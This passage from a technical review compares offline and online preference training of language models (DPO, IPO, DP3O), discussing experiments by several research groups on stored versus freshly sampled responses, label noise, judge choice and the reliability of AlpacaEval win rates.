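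Tang and colleagues also shuffled the saved pairs to varying degrees. Small amounts of shuffling made little difference to the curve, and performance dropped only with substantial shuffling. Responses from a slightly earlier version of the policy apparently work almost as well as fresh ones.

The full shuffle moves poor early responses to the end of training, where they might undo what the policy has learned. In another test, Tang and colleagues removed those responses by sampling both sides of every pair from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate. The gold model then labelled the pairs. Offline training on this data improved only slightly on the starting policy, even after 20,000 steps.

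They regard this as a failure of existing theory, in which offline IPO should improve on whoever wrote the data. The theoretical solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{p(y \succ \mu \mid x)/\beta},$$

where $p(y \succ \mu \mid x)$ is the probability that the gold model prefers $y$ to a response from the data's writer, $\mu$. The derivation assumes that $\mu$ could produce every possible response, and Tang and colleagues suspect that this assumption is what fails. The formula also promises less than they imply. At $\beta = 0.1$, it can raise the best response relative to the worst by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the starting policy is much less likely than that to write what $\mu$ writes, even the exact solution may fall well short of $\mu$.

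To find out which property of a stored dataset does help, Tang and colleagues built others from successive versions of the online policy, again with gold labels:

| One response from | The other response from | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy (approximately) | Starting policy (approximately) | Hard to beat; this is the ordinary stored dataset |
| Starting policy | Online policy at step 800 | Similar overall, with the better of the two varying by dataset |
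| Online policy at step 800 | Online policy at step 4,000 | Worse than with one response from the starting policy |
| Online policy at step 4,000 | Online policy at step 4,000 | Little improvement on the starting policy |

The third dataset still gave poor results, even though its paired responses differed greatly in quality. Having at least one response from the policy about to be trained mattered more than having two good ones. This gives developers choosing among stored datasets a reason not to judge them by response quality alone.

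Swamy and colleagues found something similar when GPT-4o both labelled the stored pairs and judged the final models. When all the stored pairs came from the starting policy, a round of online DPO from that same policy did about as well as offline DPO. Both runs trained on the same sort of response, and the online run only replaced GPT-4o's labels with a reward model's. The gain mentioned earlier for single-source pairs appeared only in a round that sampled from the offline-trained policy, and the model from that round had also trained for longer in total. Fresh sampling may therefore add little until training has changed the policy.

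### Better classification does not mean better writing

Tang and colleagues also considered whether the proxy simply judges responses better than an offline policy does. A policy can be used as a judge by choosing the response that has gained more log-probability relative to the reference model. On the stored pairs, the proxies reached 70 to 90 percent agreement with the gold labels during training, depending on the dataset, while the offline policies peaked at around 70 percent.

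The proxies remained more accurate than the policies on new responses from the online run, but their accuracy declined as training continued and the policy's responses became less like the pairs the proxies had learned from. Tang and colleagues suggest that this decline partly explains why the online policy's win rate eventually fell. Each point on their accuracy curves is based on 64 pairs, with a standard error of about five percentage points, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The proxies also had a design advantage because they read both responses together, whereas a policy scores each one separately.

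This is the familiar weakness of a frozen judge, and it appears here even though the gold preferences never change and the stored labels remain correct.

However, greater accuracy in classifying the stored pairs did not lead to better responses. The offline policies classified 60 to 70 percent of the pairs correctly by the end of training, and the online policies slightly under 50 percent, yet the online policies produced better responses. Among offline checkpoints, accuracy correlated little with win rate. A developer who tracks only accuracy on stored pairs could therefore see it rise steadily while the responses improve very little.

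The probabilities of the stored responses suggest how this happens. In every run, the policy became less likely to write the *chosen* responses, and the decline was steepest in offline training. The loss can still fall because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the earlier DPO example, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40. Suppose training lowers these to −50 and −60. The policy now ranks the pair correctly, but the chosen response is about 3,000 times less probable than before. The difference between the log-ratios is 12, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.263.

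In online training, the current policy generates both responses. Making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely directly changes the policy's output, and the next batch reflects the change.

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a loss that trains the policy to imitate the winner of each pair and ignores the loser, so it cannot be reduced by lowering both probabilities. Online training still beat training on the original stored pairs, except on Chat Arena. But offline training on the shuffled online data now did about as well as the online run. Receiving responses at the wrong time therefore seems to hurt mainly with losses that contrast two responses, which include DPO. With imitation, it was enough to have good responses somewhere in the data, although someone must still complete an online run to produce them.

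Chat Arena was the exception in several tests. With the IPO loss, offline training on shuffled online data came much closer to matching online training on Chat Arena than on the other datasets. With the imitation loss, training on ordinary stored pairs worked as well as online training or slightly better. Tang and colleagues suggest that imitating the winning response may be enough for this dataset. A plausible reason is that many Chat Arena answers come from chatbots far more capable than a 770-million-parameter T5 model, which could improve a lot by copying them. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

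### Larger policies and a learned judge

To test whether larger policies generalise well enough from stored pairs to make fresh ones unnecessary, Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters while keeping the proxy at 770 million. As the policies grew, the offline results improved only slowly relative to the best online result at each size. On two of the three datasets in this test, offline training on shuffled online data closed the gap much faster. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap for large models than for small ones. On Chat Arena, the online and offline policies performed similarly at 3 billion parameters.

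Tang and colleagues conclude that scaling up is unlikely to remove the problem. Their results support this for an older family of models, up to 11 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that they did not test state-of-the-art models.

Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, used a similar design with larger policies, versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their gold judge was Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a reward model from NVIDIA. They sampled the stored responses from the starting policy on 120,000 prompts. Besides DPO, they used a loss that fits the policy to the reward scores of four responses at once, so that it can learn how much better one response is than another. The table gives the percentage of held-out prompts on which the gold judge scored the trained policy's response above the starting policy's.

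| Training | Judge that supplies the training signal | 8B policy | 70B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Gold judge | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| Offline, four scored responses | Gold judge | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| Online, four scored responses | Gold judge | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Online, four scored responses | Reward model trained on the stored pairs | 57.3 | 52.9 |

With the same loss and the gold judge available throughout, fresh responses added more than eight points at both sizes, so the gain from sampling doesn't disappear at 70 billion parameters. But Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far behind the leading models of late 2026, and no experiment of this kind has established whether the gain holds for them.

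The last row contradicts the pattern in the smaller studies. It is the only online row that uses no judgements beyond the stored pairs. Online training there scored well below offline DPO, and the 70B policy ended barely ahead of its starting point. As training progressed, the learned reward model's scores kept rising while the gold judge's scores fell. The gold judge's scores eventually fell for the policies trained by Tang and colleagues too, but only after peaking higher than they had in offline training.

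Sun and colleagues conclude that simply training a reward model on the preference data is probably not enough, and leave better methods for later work. Their experiments do not establish why their learned judge failed so early. It had to imitate a 340-billion-parameter model, which may be harder than imitating an 11-billion-parameter one, and their online runs used it to score new responses at every step. Whatever the cause, the result limits the claim that fresh responses are worth having even with imperfect labels, since the labels still have to be good enough.

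Sun and colleagues ran several rounds with the gold judge, regenerating the offline pairs at the start of each one. Both methods kept improving, and the gap between them narrowed from round to round. Refreshing the stored data from time to time seems to provide much of the gain from online sampling.

### Improving the labels without new responses

Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) tested their method, which blends stored labels with reward-model estimates and needs no new responses, on single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The gold model was a reward model built on Mistral 7B. They sampled a new label for each pair from its Bradley–Terry probabilities, so a response with a slightly lower score was still labelled as preferred quite often. They estimate that about 30 percent of the labels contradicted the gold model's ranking before they added any noise.

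The policies were versions of Pythia, a family of open research models, with 2.8 billion parameters. The training set was small, with about 4,700 prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared three methods:

- Ordinary DPO made one pass over the stored pairs with the gold model's yes-or-no labels.
- Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O), the method with blended labels, used the same stored pairs. Its reward model also had 2.8 billion parameters.
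- Iterative DPO ran three rounds, each on a different third of the prompts. The policy wrote eight responses to every prompt, and the fitted reward model picked the best and the worst.

In DP3O, the target probability for the chosen response is

$$t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

where $\hat p$ is the fitted reward model's probability that the chosen response is better and $\alpha$ is the weight on the stored label. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary DPO. If $\hat p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, the target is 0.7. Training pushes the two responses apart while the policy's implied probability is below 0.7 and pulls them back together once it is above. Ordinary DPO has a target of 1 for every pair, so it always pushes them further apart, even when the judge could easily have gone the other way.

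The gold model compared each policy's responses with the starting policy's responses and with the chosen responses in the dataset. The average is the mean of the two resulting win rates, in percent.

| Method | Against the starting policy | Against the chosen responses | Average | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | 78.6 | 47.9 | 63.3 | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O on stored pairs | 82.7 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 1.55 hours |
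| Iterative DPO after three rounds | 84.3 | 61.1 | 72.7 | 2.67 hours |

DP3O gained 4.7 points without any new responses. Two methods that assume the same 30 percent error rate for every label averaged 54.7 and 58.3, worse than ordinary DPO, so the benefit came from information about individual pairs. Taking the probabilities from a DPO-trained policy helped less than taking them from a separate reward model.

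Zhang and colleagues say DP3O and iterative DPO perform comparably. This fits their win rates against the starting policy, which are less than two points apart. Against the dataset's chosen responses, which are harder to beat, iterative DPO leads by almost eight points. With 2,500 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, so this lead is too large to dismiss as noise in the test set, although results could vary more between training runs.

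Another experiment helps explain that difference. Zhang and colleagues ran iterative DPO without a separate reward model, using the probabilities of a DPO-trained policy to rank the new responses. This averaged 66.8, 3.5 points above offline DPO. Adding the separate reward model raised the average to 72.7. When they also replaced the yes-or-no labels on new responses with the reward model's probabilities, the average rose to 74.3, compared with 68.0 for probability labels on stored responses.

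New responses added about six points even when both sides of the comparison had soft labels, and a better judge added about six points when both sides had new responses, so neither explains the whole gap. The gain from new responses also includes the effect of how they were chosen, because the iterative method trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, while the stored data had only two. Sampling eight responses per prompt in advance from the starting policy and picking the best and worst would have separated the effect of the responses' age from the effect of how they were chosen.

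Zhang and colleagues then replaced the gold reward model with a Mistral-based AI judge, whose preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model fitted to the judge's labels agreed with it 82.4 percent of the time, and DP3O using that model's probabilities beat the starting policy in 77.1 percent of comparisons. A smaller AI judge, given only a prompt, agreed with the gold judge 52.2 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. DP3O using the smaller judge's probabilities still won 70.4 percent of comparisons, even though it gave no weight to the stored labels. Accurate labels therefore can't be the only source of the improvement in that test. Some of the win rate may reflect a general change in the responses that the gold judge happens to prefer.

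They also tried DP3O on UltraFeedback, without a gold model. With Mistral 7B, DP3O had a length-controlled win rate of 17.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1 percent for DPO. With Llama 3 8B, the rates were 19.3 and 18.2 percent. They took the DPO figures from earlier published work, so small differences in training could account for part of DP3O's advantage. On Mistral 7B, DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO in roughly half the computing time. For a developer who cannot sample repeatedly, better labels on old responses are a reasonable substitute for new responses, at least with models of this size.

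### When the labels themselves are wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much error the fitted reward model could stand by reversing a random share of the stored labels. If the gold model prefers A to B 80 percent of the time, reversing 30 percent of the labels leaves 62 percent in favour of A, and reversing 45 percent leaves 53 percent. The average win rates fell as follows:

| Labels reversed | DPO on stored pairs | DP3O on stored pairs | Iterative DPO |
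|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| 30 percent | 49.1 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| 45 percent | 37.6 | 39.9 | 11.3 |

At 30 percent, iterative DPO still beat ordinary DPO but had fallen behind DP3O. At 45 percent, its responses beat those of the starting policy in only 16.8 percent of comparisons. Ordinary DPO won 52.1 percent, which made it about as good as the starting policy. The average for iterative DPO fell with each round of new responses, from 19.3 after the first to 12.8 after the second and 11.3 after the third.

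Random errors in stored labels partly cancel out. A policy trained directly on pairs that favour the worse response nearly as often as the better one mostly learns very little. A reward model fitted to the same pairs turns whatever accidental pattern it finds into a consistent rule. It then scores eight new responses by that rule, and the highest and lowest become a labelled pair, with nothing to show how uncertain the label is. DPO trains on those labels, and the next round starts from the resulting policy. DP3O did better because it uses the reward model's probabilities, which are near one half when the model is poorly informed and so hardly change the policy.

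The small dataset probably made the collapse worse. For two responses of similar quality, reversing 45 percent of the labels leaves each comparison with about 1 percent of its statistical information, so 4,700 pairs carry about as much information as 47 clean ones. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 clean comparisons were barely better than chance. Iterative DPO might not collapse at the same error rate if the dataset were much larger.

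Random errors also don't simulate an outdated judge well. If the people or the model behind the labels have changed their standards, the old labels are wrong in a consistent direction, so their errors will not cancel out. A reward model fitted to them would apply the old preference to new responses, and fresh sampling might even make the policy reach the outdated target sooner.

The judge's preferences never change in these experiments, because the same simulated judge defines the correct labels and scores the finished policy. Their evidence about old data therefore concerns only old responses. Measuring the harm from outdated labels would take two simulated judges that disagree, one to label the stored pairs and another to score the finished policy.

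## Comparisons on chat models: other models' responses against the model's own

Gold-model experiments are good at isolating causes, but most developers are deciding how to train a chat model of seven or eight billion parameters with a public dataset such as UltraFeedback. They can train on the responses in the dataset, or keep only the prompts and have their own model answer them.

Two papers from 2024 argued for using the model's own responses. Guo and colleagues proposed the online AI feedback method described earlier, and Tajwar and colleagues published *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Other groups that year found little gain or even a loss. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) attributes part of the disagreement to how the studies were designed. Several compared DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, which changed the training algorithm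 as well as the data. Tajwar and colleagues controlled their comparison more tightly, but in a setting unlike the usual fine-tuning of a chat model. As noted earlier, many comparisons also change the judge along with the responses.

### One judge for stored and fresh pairs

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same judge to label stored and fresh pairs, so outdated labels cannot explain any difference between the runs. The judge was PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that reads two responses together and picks one. The stored pairs were about 61,000 from UltraFeedback, and PairRM's labels replaced GPT-4's. For the fresh pairs, the model being trained wrote two responses to each of the same prompts, and PairRM labelled those too.

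Sun and colleagues trained three models that were at different stages of training. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human preferences. The Zephyr model, built on Mistral 7B, had been trained to follow instructions but had seen no preference data. Sun and colleagues instruction-tuned the third model, Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, themselves. Each model went through two rounds of DPO with $\beta = 0.01$, in every order of stored and own responses. At the start of each own-response round, the policy generated new responses and the latest model became the new reference. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

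| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 gained three times as much from one round of training on its own responses as from one round on stored responses, and a second stored round added nothing. In the first round, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from stored responses as from its own. After Zephyr had trained on stored responses once, though, a round on its own responses added 12.5 points, while another stored round added only 3.0. Zephyr reached 33.3 percent by training on stored responses first and then its own, but only 22.2 percent in the reverse order.

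The changes in the Phi-2 column are hard to interpret because most are not much larger than the sampling error. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 5 percent has a sampling error of up to about 0.8 points.

The stored and fresh pairs also differed in how they were selected. The stored ones were UltraFeedback's usual pairs, which match the best response with a random one, mostly from two different models. Each fresh pair contained two random draws from one model. The stored pairs therefore probably showed larger contrasts, which might affect a weak model more than which model wrote the responses.

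### Two stages, or simply better responses?

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing alignment into two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the model rarely writes responses the judge rates highly, so it needs varied examples from other sources. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, it writes decent responses and gains more from comparisons between good ones. On this account, Llama 3 started in the second stage, Phi-2 stayed in the first, and Zephyr moved to the second after a round of training on stored pairs.

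This explanation only restates the results in the table. To test it, the researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each prompt twice, used PairRM to label the preferred answer, and trained Zephyr on those pairs. Like the UltraFeedback responses, these were not Zephyr's own, but they were better and less varied. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama answer to the chosen UltraFeedback answer in 58.8 percent of comparisons, after a correction for length.

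| Pairs used to train Zephyr | Starting model | After one round on stored pairs |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 23.8 |
| Written by Llama 3 | 13.5 | 29.3 |
| Written by Zephyr itself | 13.7 | 33.3 |

In the first round, Llama's responses helped Zephyr about as little as its own did, so neither the quality of the responses nor the fact alone that other models wrote them explains why UltraFeedback was more useful. In the second round, both of the less varied sets beat UltraFeedback, and Zephyr's own responses beat Llama's by four points. This comparison between Zephyr's and Llama's responses is the closest the study comes to a clean test of response staleness, since only the model that wrote the responses differs, while the judge, prompts and sampling method stay the same. However, the four-point difference appears only after correcting for length. The uncorrected win rates were 37.0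 percent with Llama's responses and 36.9 percent with Zephyr's own.

The evidence for "diversity first, quality later" is weaker than the evidence that something changes between rounds. UltraFeedback is more varied but lower in quality than the Llama pairs, so separating the effects of diversity and quality would also require a varied set of good responses and a uniform set of poor ones. Sun and colleagues also measure diversity in an unusual way, by tracking the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses during training. This difference swings widely for UltraFeedback and stays near zero for the Llama pairs. It measures how differently the model treats the two responses in a pair, and it could be large for a dataset that covers few styles or topics.

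#### Testing which stage a model is in

Sun and colleagues also offer a cheap way to choose between the two kinds of data before training:

1. Take about 2,000 prompts and have the current policy write two responses to each.
2. For every prompt, compare each of the policy's responses with each of the two stored ones, which makes four comparisons.
3. Let the judge that will label the training data decide each comparison.
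4. If the stored responses win more often, train on them. Otherwise, train on the policy's own.

They estimate the cost at 3.2 percent of a pass through the full dataset.

The reasoning behind it starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, under which differences in log-probability reproduce the judge's preferences:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2 \mid x)\big).$$

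Good training data should come from a source close to $\pi_G$, meaning one that ranks responses as the judge does. If each source assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the other source's, the policy agrees with the judge exactly when the judge prefers the policy's response, so agreement can be measured by counting wins. Sun and colleagues found that this assumption held for the policies in 84 to 97 percent of comparisons, which also shows how much the stored responses differed from the policies' own writing. They could not check it for UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of models.

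Llama 3 won between 62 and 69 percent of these comparisons at each stage of training, and its own responses were always better training data than stored ones. Phi-2 won about a quarter, and stored responses were always slightly better. Zephyr's win rate rose from 40 percent at the start to 66 percent after a round of training on stored responses, which matches the change in its better training data from stored responses to its own.

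The rule's wrong recommendation came after Zephyr had trained on its own responses. Those responses won 58 percent of the time, so the rule recommended training on more of them, but training on stored pairs then gained 8.5 points and training on Zephyr's own responses only 5.5. Sun and colleagues reply that Zephyr's responses were the weaker ones, since GPT-4 Turbo preferred them to the stored responses only 46 percent of the time. The two percentages may not be comparable, because their quality measure uses only the chosen stored response as the opponent, while the test uses both stored responses. Still, this shows how much the rule depends on its judge, since a model can pass the test with one judge and fail it with the other if PairRM and the final evaluator disagree.

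Stored responses also worked better in all further runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, as the rule predicted, though Pythia's win rate never reached 3 percent. With SLiC-HF, a different loss for preference pairs, the rule mostly held but failed badly once. It predicted that a Llama 3 model already trained on stored responses would do better with its own, but the win rate fell from 28.9 to 12.7 percent.

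The test works well as a rule of thumb, since the responses the judge prefers are usually the ones to train on. But it doesn't measure diversity. Its success is evidence for preferring better responses, which a developer can accept without accepting the two-stage account.

### Mathematics, creative writing and mixed data

Li and Khashabi suspected that a single win rate might hide differences between tasks, because Tang and colleagues had found the smallest gap on Chat Arena, the dataset closest to everyday requests. Li and Khashabi used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, that had been instruction-tuned but had not yet had preference training. A 27-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork family scored both the UltraFeedback responses and the models' own, so here too the labels came from one judge.

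Li and Khashabi then sorted AlpacaEval 2 prompts by task. For Llama 3.1, training on its own responses beat training on stored ones by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, but lost by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Longer answers did not account for the advantage on mathematics and coding. They conclude that training on the model's own responses helps where an answer is right or wrong, and that training on stored responses helps where people may reasonably prefer different answers.

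The mathematics and coding differences are large enough to take seriously, though an AI judge's preferences are an odd way to measure them, since nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The creative-writing and recommendation results are weaker. A category with 80 prompts and a win rate of 30 percent would have a standard error of about five points, so a three-point difference could easily be chance. The paper's initial hypothesis, that the source of the responses hardly matters for open-ended tasks, fits the results in these two categories about as well as its conclusion does.

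Averaged over all tasks, the two sources performed almost equally well, and an equal mix of them did better than either alone. All runs used the same number of pairs, and the figures are again length-controlled win rates.

| Starting model and dataset | Before DPO | Stored | Own | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tülu 3, HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
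| Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

Li and Khashabi report an average gain of 6.03 points from mixing, but that figure matches only the Tülu rows. The average gain is 3.0 points for Llama 3.1 and 4.5 over all four rows. On eight other benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, mixing added about a point.

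It is less clear why mixing helps. UltraFeedback may add variety because its responses come from many models. Li and Khashabi tried to get variety from Llama 3.1 alone, by prompting for different answers or sampling more randomly, and reached only 21.4 to 26.9 percent. But the responses were also much worse, according to the reward model, so the experiment suggests that variety helps little when quality falls with it, but doesn't rule out variety as the reason mixing helps.

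They also trained Llama 3.1 on subsets of UltraFeedback selected by different methods. One method kept the pairs to which the model assigned the highest probability, and another kept the pairs with the highest reward scores. If response staleness were the main problem with stored data, the most probable pairs should have worked best. Instead, selecting by reward did better than every other method at four of the five subset sizes. This is evidence against the staleness account, but it isn't decisive, because a sum of log-probabilities is higher for short responses and the first method may therefore have favored them. Mixing the model's own responses with only the best-scoring 40 percent of stored pairs worked better than the ordinary mixture.

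### The quality of the chosen response

Pan and colleagues, whose formula for DPO's target appeared earlier, directly tested the effect of response quality. They used the same Tülu 3 starting model and Skywork reward model. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected five responses from other models and ranked them. They then varied one response in the pair at a time.

When the rejected response was always the worst one, choosing progressively higher-ranked responses raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8 to 26.7, 30.9 and finally 36.5 percent. When the chosen response was always the best one, rejecting the second-best response instead of the worst lowered the win rate only from 36.5 to 33.6 percent. In another experiment, nearly halving the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses, while keeping the chosen responses identical, lowered the win rate by only 1.4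 points. The quality of the chosen response therefore matters far more than how much worse the rejected response is.

Much of this gain seems to come from imitating the best stored responses. Pan and colleagues ran a version of DPO in which the chosen response was always the best stored one and the current policy wrote the rejected one. It reached 37.6 percent. Fine-tuning the model to reproduce the best stored responses, with no rejected ones, reached 35.8 percent.

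The DPO gradient explains the similarity. When $\beta$ is small, every pair has a weight close to one half, so the gradient is roughly

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big].$$

If the policy writes $y_r$, the second term averages to zero. It pushes down every response in proportion to how often it occurs, which changes nothing because the probabilities of all responses must still add up to one. The remaining term raises the probability of the chosen response, which is what imitation does. The next term in the approximation adds a KL penalty.

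The model's own responses were still useful in small amounts. When Pan and colleagues mixed in pairs whose rejected response came from the policy, a 10 percent share raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 percent, and a 20 percent share did about the same. When the chosen responses were poor, the gain was only about two points. The gradient argument doesn't predict a five-point gain but is consistent with one. It assumes that responses are drawn at random from the policy, whereas Pan and colleagues generated several responses and selected among them by score, so the second term need not vanish.

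These results all concern stored responses that differ in quality. Pan and colleagues did not compare a stored chosen response with an equally good one written by the policy, so their results cannot show that who wrote a response doesn't matter when quality is equal.

### Which of its own responses should a model compare?

A developer who generates new responses also has to decide which two to pair, and usually pairs the best with the worst. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) found in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that DPO sometimes did better with two random responses, ranked by the same judge. Their paper introduces another training method, but they tuned DPO unusually carefully for a baseline, trying nine combinations of learning rate and $\beta$ for each kind of data.

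For each prompt, the chat model wrote six responses, and a reward model called ArmoRM judged them. The pair was either the best and worst of the six or two chosen at random. The stored pairs came from UltraFeedback, with GPT-4's labels, or from Magpie-Air, a synthetic dataset in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five responses per prompt and ArmoRM picked the best and worst. The table shows the average ArmoRM reward on held-out prompts, which is comparable only within a dataset.

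| Starting model | Stored dataset and its judge | Before | Stored | Own, best and worst | Own, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Magpie-Air, ArmoRM | 0.1519 | 0.1903 | 0.1761 | 0.1804 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Magpie-Air, ArmoRM | 0.1598 | 0.1783 | 0.1820 | 0.1810 |
| Tülu 3 8B | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | 0.1293 | 0.1452 | 0.1491 | 0.1485 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | 0.1349 | 0.1381 | 0.1484 | 0.1458 |

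Random pairs clearly won in the first row and lost, mostly narrowly, in the others. After a correction for length, they did better on Magpie-Air and worse on UltraFeedback with both models. Each setting had only one training run, which is too few to support a general rule. Still, the results weaken the assumption that the widest gap is always best, and they agree with the small effect of the gap in the experiments of Pan and colleagues. One possible reason is that the reward model is most likely to be wrong, or influenced by length, on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, though Matrenok and colleagues did not test this.

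The Magpie-Air rows are also useful because the two sides differ almost only in which model wrote the responses. The judge is the same, and the selection rule is nearly the same (best and worst of five against best and worst of six). Tülu 3 gained much more from a stronger model's stored responses, while Mistral, which started with a higher reward, gained slightly more from its own.

On UltraFeedback, both models did better when trained on their own responses than on the stored pairs, but the comparison is unfair to the stored pairs. GPT-4 labelled the stored pairs, while ArmoRM labelled the fresh ones and also graded the finished models. Some of the advantage may come from training on labels from the same model that did the grading. Relabelling the stored pairs with ArmoRM would show how much.

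Matrenok and colleagues also tried the remedy that Rafailov and colleagues had suggested for mismatched data, imitating the chosen responses before running DPO. This brings a model closer to the stored responses, which is only a good idea if they are better than its own. On Magpie-Air, imitation raised Mistral's reward after DPO on stored pairs from 0.1783 to 0.1901, slightly above anything Mistral achieved with its own responses. On UltraFeedback, imitation alone made both models worse than when they started.

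### Where the results agree, and where they conflict

Comparing the starting model with the models that wrote the stored responses resolves many of the apparent contradictions. Zephyr, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Tülu 3 on Magpie-Air had responses from stronger models to learn from, and they gained more from stored pairs than from their own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had little to learn from UltraFeedback, which contains answers from models as weak as Alpaca-7B. "Stored" and "own" are therefore poor names for the choice, because the same UltraFeedback responses can be better than one model's own but worse than another's.

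Neither the quality of the responses nor the contrast between them fully explains these results. Llama 3's responses were better than UltraFeedback's, but the untrained Zephyr still learned much less from them. Two random answers from Llama 3 may have been too alike, since Pan and colleagues' formula implies that DPO has nothing to learn if the chosen and rejected responses come from nearly the same distribution. But Llama 3 itself learned a great deal from such pairs.

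The strength of the KL penalty also matters. Using their own training method on Tülu 3 and Magpie-Air, Matrenok and colleagues found that the model's own responses worked better under a strong penalty ($\beta = 0.1$), but that stored responses gave the highest reward of all under a weak one ($\beta = 0.003$). This would make sense if only a weak penalty lets the model change enough to match responses from a stronger model. Values of $\beta$ are not directly comparable between methods, but two studies of DPO could likewise reach opposite conclusions because their penalties differed in strength.

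Two studies still conflict on how much a model gains from training on its own responses. Sun and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Li and Khashabi used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models started from almost the same length-controlled win rate, 24.6 and 24.4 percent, and both trained on UltraFeedback prompts. Stored responses raised the win rate by 3.1 points in one study and 3.5 in the other, but the model's own responses raised it by 9.5 points in Sun and colleagues' study and only 2.9 in Li and Khashabi's. The starting win rates and the prompts cannot explain that difference. The judges, model versions and training settings also differed, and Li and Khashabi acknowledge that they may have missed the best settings. Sun and colleagues got the larger gain with a tiny judge, which would be unexpected if label quality were decisive. Until someone tests both judges with the same training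 settings, the size of the benefit from own responses is uncertain by a factor of about three, even within one model family.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the advantage of training on a model's own responses extends beyond English. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained models with 9 billion and 3 billion parameters on their own answers in seven languages, using a reward model that had learned its preferences from English data. Both models improved, and replacing their answers with another model's reduced the benefit. However, all the models in these comparisons are small, and none resembles the leading systems of late 2026. A frontier model has few stronger models whose responses it could be trained on, which would seem to favour using its own, but these experiments did not test models at that level.

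### How much an AI judge's win rate can show

Three of the studies started from the same public Tülu 3 checkpoint and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 before any preference training. Li and Khashabi got 8.5 percent, Pan and colleagues 12.7, and Matrenok and colleagues 18.1. This spread of almost ten points is larger than most of the effects discussed here, so comparing win rates across papers is close to meaningless. Comparing gains is also risky, because a point may be easier to gain from 8 percent than from 18.

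Matrenok and colleagues identify one likely cause, which is that AlpacaEval does not specify how a model should sample its answers. For Llama 3 8B, one group always took the most probable next token and penalised repetition, while another tried several levels of randomness and reported results at a fairly high one. Comparisons within a paper avoid this problem if every model uses the same settings.

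The choice of judge can also reverse a result. When a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 compared the 3-billion-parameter *CroCo* model with its untrained starting point, the trained model won in all seven main languages, with 55.5 percent in English. When Mistral's Magistral Small was the judge, the trained model lost in Danish and English, with 47.4 percent in English. Zhang and colleagues trust Magistral less because it was less accurate than the Qwen judge on a multilingual test of judging. Most papers report results from only one judge, so readers can't tell whether another would agree.

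AlpacaEval 2 may also favor models trained on stored data. Its usual judge is a GPT-4 model from November 2023, and the answers to beat also come from GPT-4. UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's responses and, unless somebody relabels it, GPT-4's preference labels. A model trained on that data may score well partly because it has learned to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Labels that a newer judge would reject could therefore still raise the model's score.

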